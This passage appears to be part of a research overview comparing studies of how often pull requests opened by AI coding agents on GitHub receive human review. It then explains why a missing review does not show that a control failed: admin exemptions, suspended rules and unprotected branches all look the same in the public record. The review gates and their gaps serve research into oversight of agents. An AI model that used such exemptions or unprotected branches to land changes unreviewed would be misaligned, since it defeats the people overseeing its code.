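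Accounts that merged at least 300 pull requests in a quarter had far less review, and their review rate fell below 30%. This doesn't show that agents were the cause, because Bodkin and colleagues selected these accounts by volume, whether or not they used AI. The rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before the study could detect any AI use. In a fixed group of active repositories, it fell less, to a median of 40%.

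The main results measure different things:

| Study | Pull requests | Period | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duma and colleagues | 33,596 by agents, merged or not | December 2024 to July 2025 | Any comment by a person | 15.9% |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Merged agent pull requests in 2,860 repositories | About May 2025 to February 2026 | Someone besides the author or requester took part | About 25% in the average project |
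| Amplifying | 230 by agents, all merged | May to June 2026 | Review by a person other than the author | 55.7% |
| Bodkin and colleagues | Merged pull requests with signs of AI in 2,135 repositories | October 2025 to June 2026 | Formal review by a person other than the author | About 72% |

The last column can't be read as a steady improvement, because the later studies cover different projects and agents, and both leave out pull requests that never merged. The large difference between AIDev's popular projects and the AI repositories suggests that where an agent works matters a great deal. Similarly, Russo found that differences between repositories accounted for about two fifths of the variation in how long agent pull requests stayed open, after allowing for the agent and the type of change.

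### Why a missing review doesn't show that a control failed

Suppose Codex opens a pull request with a fix through Ana's account in a public repository, and she merges it three minutes later without a review. The repository may not require approvals, in which case GitHub worked as configured. If the repository does require them, Ana may be exempt as an administrator, someone may have suspended the rule, or the fix may have gone into an unprotected branch. The public record of the pull request could look the same in every case.

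A recorded review is equally ambiguous. Ben may have reviewed the fix because GitHub required it or simply because Ana asked him to.

A repository's public files show little about its review rules. Lulla and colleagues found that CODEOWNERS files are rare, and these files don't show whether an owner's approval is mandatory. Written policies on agents' contributions are even rarer. Russo found one in force in only 7 of 316 repositories.

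Chung and Hassan couldn't check the settings because AIDev doesn't include them and only administrators can read a repository's branch protection rules through GitHub's API. No published study appears to have matched these settings to agent pull requests across public repositories. Manji did so for one private repository, using administrator access.

Rulesets partly solve this problem, because anyone who can read a repository can see which ones are active. Researchers could save public projects' rulesets every week and compare them with later merges. They would still miss older branch protection rules, so a project without a visible ruleset could still require approvals, and they might not see who was exempt. They also couldn't recover the rules that applied to AIDev's pull requests in 2025. But if a ruleset required an approval and an agent's change merged without one, that would show that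 someone had used an exemption or that the rule hadn't worked.
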